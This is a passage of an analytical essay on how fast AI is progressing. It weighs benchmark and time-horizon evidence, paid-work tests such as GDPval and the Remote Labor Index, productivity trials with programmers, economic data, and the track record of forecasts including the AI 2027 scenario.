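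Cotra also argues that the effect could compound, since faster progress produces better models, which speed up research further. Taken at face value, this points to superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems develop their own successors, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The model that gives Cotra her large multiplier also includes two limits on progress, since experiments need compute and good ideas get harder to find. The redacted evidence might help settle whether AI improves fast enough to overcome both.

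### Naam's objection and the later evidence

Naam estimates that time horizons for real work inside Google and OpenAI are far shorter than those on benchmarks, and he argues that the gap is widening. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the best-known forecasts implied.

This is good evidence against those forecasts, and it makes the AECI risky to use as a measure of useful work. It bears less directly on METR's finding, because progress can fall short of an aggressive forecast and still be faster than it was a year earlier, and a few months of OpenAI data can't show how fast progress was before then. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

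METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models. It found continued exponential growth in some abilities, which is not in itself a sign of acceleration. The update's tests of judgement matter more for the dispute. Models that can't design a useful evaluation or weigh an argument well could speed up research by writing code and running experiments, but people would still have to choose what to work on. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fell short on such open-ended tasks, and said understanding them properly would take much more work.

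## Do gains on tests show up in real work?

A better test score changes little in the world unless the model can also complete whole pieces of paid work and help people who already know their jobs, and unless their employers produce more as a result. National statistics move only when enough employers do so. Changes become harder to trace back to AI at each step.

### Paid tasks

GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, covers 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a customer's quote from a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

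Other experts from the same occupation then compare the model's work with the professional's without being told which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first results in 2025, at 47.6%. In spring 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Because ties count, a model that equals the experts would score slightly above 50%. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. Two equally good workers who tied that often would each win or tie 57%, and GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly above that at 74%.

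The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls scores towards the middle, so it can't explain a score of 85%, but a shared taste for tidy documents might explain part of it. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs originally contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues removed them by adding a general instruction to check the work. That instruction and other small changes to GPT-5's instructions raised its win rate by five points.

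AI looks much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. One project was a 3D model of a set of earbuds, with five animations showing their features. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5, and the average price was $633. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

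The best agent of 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which would have earned it $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The evaluators judged 46% of the agents' submissions poor in quality and 36% incomplete. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1%, before a small revision. Some of the sixfold rise came from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project (Brand and Burnham) and a spending limit of $30 (Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The agents of July 2026 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Under these newer conditions, Fable 5 scored nearly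 twice as much as Opus 4.8, but its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical work | Research, writing, spreadsheets | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in the first results (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
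| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5 therefore appears to match experts on one test but fails nearly all the freelance projects on the other. In February, Brand and Burnham attributed this kind of gap to longer projects and to models' weakness with images, sound and video. In July, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, which counts against the first explanation, though the pattern is uncertain because there were so few successes. A third test, APEX-Agents, also counts against it. Its tasks, drawn from banking, consulting and law, take people about two hours, yet the best score in February was only 30%. The tasks are deliberately hard for models, and the relevant files are buried among irrelevant ones. The kind of work and how messy the materials are seem to matter more than how long the work takes.

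People also have to do the grading. The Center built an automatic judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. An automatic judge that scores old models accurately but new ones too high would exaggerate both how capable the new models are and how fast models are improving.

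Both tests still leave out much ordinary work. The model gets complete instructions, as in METR's time-horizon tasks, and never has to ask a client what they meant. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance dropped when they gave models less context. Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to change jobs without replacing them, because people would spend more of their time delegating and checking. Margondai and colleagues add that the often-repeated claim that models work a hundred times faster and cheaper includes only the cost of running the model, and leaves out the time people spend specifying the task and checking the result.

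### Trials with people who know their jobs

A controlled trial can show whether AI helps people with work that hasn't been simplified for a test. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers working on large public software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in all, and a simulated coin toss decided for most of the tasks whether AI was allowed. When it was, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

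Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. This gap between estimates and the measured result is the strongest reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff.

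The result is much weaker evidence about programming in general. People with years of experience on a project have the least to gain from a tool that has no background on it, and fewer than half of the developers in the study had used Cursor before. Earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for set exercises by 21% to 56%. Becker and colleagues objected that such exercises are unlike most real work and often resemble the models' training data.

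METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the original group's time by 18% (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group's by 4% (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers both results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

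A trial can miss a large effect if programmers keep some of their tasks out of it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves no time on seven of them and cuts the other three to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR measures no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some programmers now run several agents at once and do other work while they wait, so it is no longer clear what "time spent on a task" means. METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the likely speed-up from recent models as material. I think that is probably right, but the programmers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove it, because they may prefer AI for making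 work less tiring. One programmer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The programmers in the first trial liked AI well enough even while it was slowing them down.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop programmers from choosing which tasks to leave out of the study, but it would probably drive away even more of the keenest AI users.

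Language models outscore people with doctorates on written biology questions, but one trial gave no sign that their help turned novices into competent laboratory workers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the group with models completed the whole series, compared with about 7% of the others. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and so few people finished that the trial can't exclude a moderate benefit. The trial also didn't cover the models of 2026.

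### More code, few more products

Programmers who finish tasks sooner may not produce more for their employers to sell. In July 2026 researchers reported that code submissions by a group of 802 developers had reached 2.09 times their baseline. Becker and colleagues had already warned about this kind of measure, because AI can make code longer without making it do more, and a programmer can split one piece of work into several submissions. The rise in submissions could therefore reflect anything from a doubling of output to hardly any change.

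Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If both increases applied to the same developers, each release would now involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

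Much of that extra code may be padding, or each release may contain more improvements. The code may also be good but waiting for people to review it, test it and decide what to ship, in which case AI has sped up one stage of production and created a backlog at the next. The downloads are harder to interpret, since users need only so much new software, however well it works.

Before AI can affect a firm's output, the firm has to use it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same question in the US Census Bureau's survey. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of individuals in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly twice the share that had used a personal computer three years after PCs were introduced. In another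 survey, 21% of American workers said in late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. None of these figures shows how much work AI does. For example, a firm counts as a user whether it has given AI to one employee or rebuilt a department around it.

### The wider economy

The link between test scores and the economy is weakest for employment and growth, because so much else affects both. Companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is a small share of the total, since American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

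The count also relies on the reasons companies give. A company that hired too many people may blame AI because that looks better, and the count misses companies that quietly leave posts unfilled because of AI. Margondai and colleagues expect people's work to shift from producing things to specifying and checking them, but in July 2026 they found little sign of this in labour-market data.

Economic statistics would probably lag even if the models were excellent. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and give this as a reason to test capability directly. The argument is sound, but the same lag makes flat statistics weak evidence against AI's abilities and a high GDPval score weak evidence that growth will follow soon.

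### New mathematics

Research is another place to look for effects outside tests, because a proof of an open problem is useful in itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model had helped solve long-standing mathematical problems, and it presented two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, the same one behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

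Outsiders can easily check only part of this. Many of the 722 manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Anyone can run the checker, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and they remain unconfirmed until other mathematicians have checked them.

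Even the checked proofs don't show how much mathematics has gained, because the checker doesn't assess whether a theorem is important or whether a specialist would have called it routine. People have to read the 722 manuscripts to judge that, which creates a backlog like the one for code awaiting release. Still, new proofs that pass the checker are strong evidence that high scores in mathematics reflect an ability that works outside the tests. They provide little evidence about video editing or nursing, where no such checker exists.

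### Overstated ability or slow adoption?

Two common explanations for the gap between test scores and economic effects are that tests overstate what models can do and that the ability is real but people are slow to use it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that adoption is slow in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own pace, and adoption depends on how fast people, firms and laws change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the headline that 40% of adults use AI misleading, because most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also doubt the tests themselves.

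In a reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that AI is spreading unusually fast, and that doctors, lawyers and programmers have started to use it without waiting for their institutions to approve. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel objected on different grounds in late 2025, calling the slow-adoption explanation "cope". If models could do an employee's job, he argued, firms would take them on faster than they hire people, since a model can read all of a company's documents in minutes and there is no risk of a bad hire. On this view, slow adoption is evidence that models lack something the job requires.

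Patel's argument works best where a buyer needs only the finished product. The Remote Labor Index is close to that case, because no manager has to reorganise anything and no regulator has to agree. Evaluators still rejected more than four-fifths of the best agent's work, so a lack of ability explains most of the gap in visual freelance projects up to July 2026. In software, by contrast, if the extra code is any good, the shortage is now in reviewing, testing and choosing what to build. But models do some of that work badly, so the two explanations are harder to separate than the debate suggests.

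An experiment with firms could separate them better. Researchers would take a large group of similar firms that already use the same model and randomly choose half to keep it for two years, while the others get every new one. All the firms could reorganise their work as they like, and the researchers would count finished products that customers pay for, not lines of code.

If output rises steadily and by about the same amount in the firms with the old model and the firms with new ones, the old model could do much more than firms first got out of it, and adoption was the main limit. If output levels off in the firms with the old model but keeps rising in the others, the old model's ability was the limit. If output hardly changes in either group, even after the firms have reorganised, while the new models' test scores keep climbing, the tests are measuring something that those firms' customers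 don't buy.

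## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

An experiment with firms would take years, but people have long recorded their forecasts of AI progress. If progress exceeded what informed people forecast, it was fast by a standard set in advance.

A forecast is useful for judging accuracy only if it has a date and a checkable outcome. The scorer records its median, which the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and its range, often a 90% interval. A good forecaster's 90% intervals should miss the result about one time in ten, sometimes by being too high and sometimes by being too low.

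Whoever scores a forecast also has to apply its original terms. Soon after a forecasting deadline in 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code, but the official record was 69.6% because the rules had banned calculators since early 2022. Sometimes a forecast can no longer be scored. Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion in 2025, but OpenAI dropped the category.

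### MATH and MMLU

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. Two tested vision, one by having models recognise actions in videos and the other by having them label small photographs altered to fool them.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
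| Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals were well calibrated and the four results were independent, there would be about a 5% chance of two or more misses. The results weren't fully independent, though, because better language models raised both the MATH and MMLU scores.

The prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would pass 50% by 2026.

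The forecast of 12.7% missed by so much partly because of luck. Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high.

Forecasters did better the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both close to the middle. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind, the site that had run the original contest, missed badly on MMLU again.

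In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on mostly geopolitical questions, at first gave a 5% chance that the top MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. The top score passed 55% in 2023. The superforecasters had apparently not taken Minerva's result into account, and they raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

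An AI Digest survey asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the actual outcomes.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
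| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters expected much faster progress than most people did. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were mostly close, but one was far too low and another was too high by a smaller margin.

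Forecasters' revenue predictions were much too low, partly because the starting figure in the survey was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that, the highest growth rate many forecasters assumed, gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual revenue.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made from programming contests. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* came out, the best model had solved none of these problems without outside tools. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

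That jump, which looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, was measured on only 15 hard problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. The test also keeps gaining new problems, so later models may score lower on a newer set. The forecast was still too low, because the question counts the best score on any set.

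*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives an even higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. Todd had predicted 23% for the end of 2026. He had also predicted 32% on FrontierMath, where models reached 94% by September. He says he wrongly expected the faster trend that began in 2024 to fade.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. With more than seven months left in the year, the horizon had already passed the public's median and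 grown by most of what the other two groups expected. A small further gain would put it above all three medians, but the question doesn't resolve until the end of December.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake in her January forecast of the 50% horizon for 2026. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

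Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics have been wrong in both directions. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, covered by Todd, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. If mathematicians confirm the proof, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. But another forecaster had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did.

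### Radiologists and self-driving cars

The best-known forecasts that overestimated progress are about jobs and cars. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton later said that he had been thinking only of reading images and had got the timing wrong. His career advice was bad, but his forecast about image reading is hard to score because he named no test.

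Promises about driverless cars were more definite. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. Neither happened on time. Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully driverless cars in a commercial ride service by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company that was developing the technology. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but the forecasters were wrong about how soon such cars would work nearly everywhere.

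Musk was also too early about AI in general. He predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rated as mostly false.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Unlike most predictions of very fast progress, it contains many dated numbers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought real progress was more likely to be slower than the scenario than faster.

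In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project grades its own scenario and estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen about three years and one month after it.

The accuracy of the individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but the actual lead was about two months at most.

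METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the forecast pace if the forecast is taken to be the graph that the group originally shared, which contained an error, and at 104% if it is taken to be a typical curve from the group's model. The 66% figure is fairer, because the graph is what readers saw in 2025.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged the results by category to keep those seven from dominating. The plain average of all 15 results is 75%, and the median is 84%.

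In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But it had also dropped some old predictions from the list, including the very inaccurate ones for mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reality had been catching up with the scenario. The group's largest error was about how much the public would worry about AI. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group saw no sign of that. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

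The latest comparison, from 10 November, covers only AI's contribution to its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimate for Anthropic to calculate that AI is making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

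If METR is right, the forecast was much too slow, but METR's estimate is very uncertain. This result and the earlier grades together do not show that the scenario as a whole is now running early.

Naam objects that the scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. The forecast was about test tasks like METR's, so his comparison doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

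Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of this at a little under 50%.

### Why the dates for general AI disagree

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of this was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the next. But on Metaculus, the forecast date for the "first general AI system" moved later during 2025, from about 2031 to about 2033.

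The questions are quite different. The system in the Metaculus question must also be able to assemble a model car with a robot, so rapid gains in mathematics and programming may hardly affect the forecast date. Small changes in wording also affect forecasts. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the answer was 2116, almost 70 years later than for every *task*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer.

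The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, with AGI defined as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. This forecast assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Judging by the expert's other dates, it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

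The Forecasting Research Institute originally presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid progress" scenario. *Introducing LEAP* now corrects this, explaining that the average expert thought 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario.

Differences in how forecasts are worded explain the gaps between their dates better than they explain why those dates change over time. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026, mostly because of new evidence. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

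A single assumption can also shift a forecast date by many years. In a passage quoted under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Scott Alexander writes that a well-known 2020 model by Cotra assumed better methods would make training 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes training about 4 times as efficient and the second 243 times.

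### Were tests underestimated and practical effects overestimated?

Forecasters have mostly expected too little of AI on benchmarks, especially in mathematics, but they were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and the altered photographs. A common summary of this record is that they also expect too much of AI in practice.

The second half fits radiologists, cars and public concern, but not revenue, which forecasters underestimated for both 2025 and 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and that they had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

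A narrower pattern fits better. Forecasters underestimated how much people would use and pay for AI, while some famous predictions of when it would replace people were much too early. A programmer will pay for a tool that is often wrong if its work is quick to check, whereas a driverless car has to cope with almost everything it meets on the road. This pattern is tentative because it compares the medians of large panels with remarks by a few well-known people.

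People also tend to remember the forecasts that make the best stories, such as Hinton's remark, which was very wrong, and Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, much of which came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises that post but lists some misses. American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the wave of AI-written propaganda he expected did not appear.

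Some forecasters will have impressive records by luck alone. If 100 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is about a 66% chance that at least one gets nine or more right. Kokotajlo's post was far more detailed than ten coin tosses, so luck is unlikely to explain everything it got right, but nobody knows how many equally detailed posts from 2021 turned out wrong and were forgotten.

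Panels such as the Forecasting Research Institute's avoid this problem by recording everyone's answers before the outcome is known, but someone still has to choose the questions. About half of AI Digest's survey, for example, concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and it had no question about nurses, lorry drivers or household robots.
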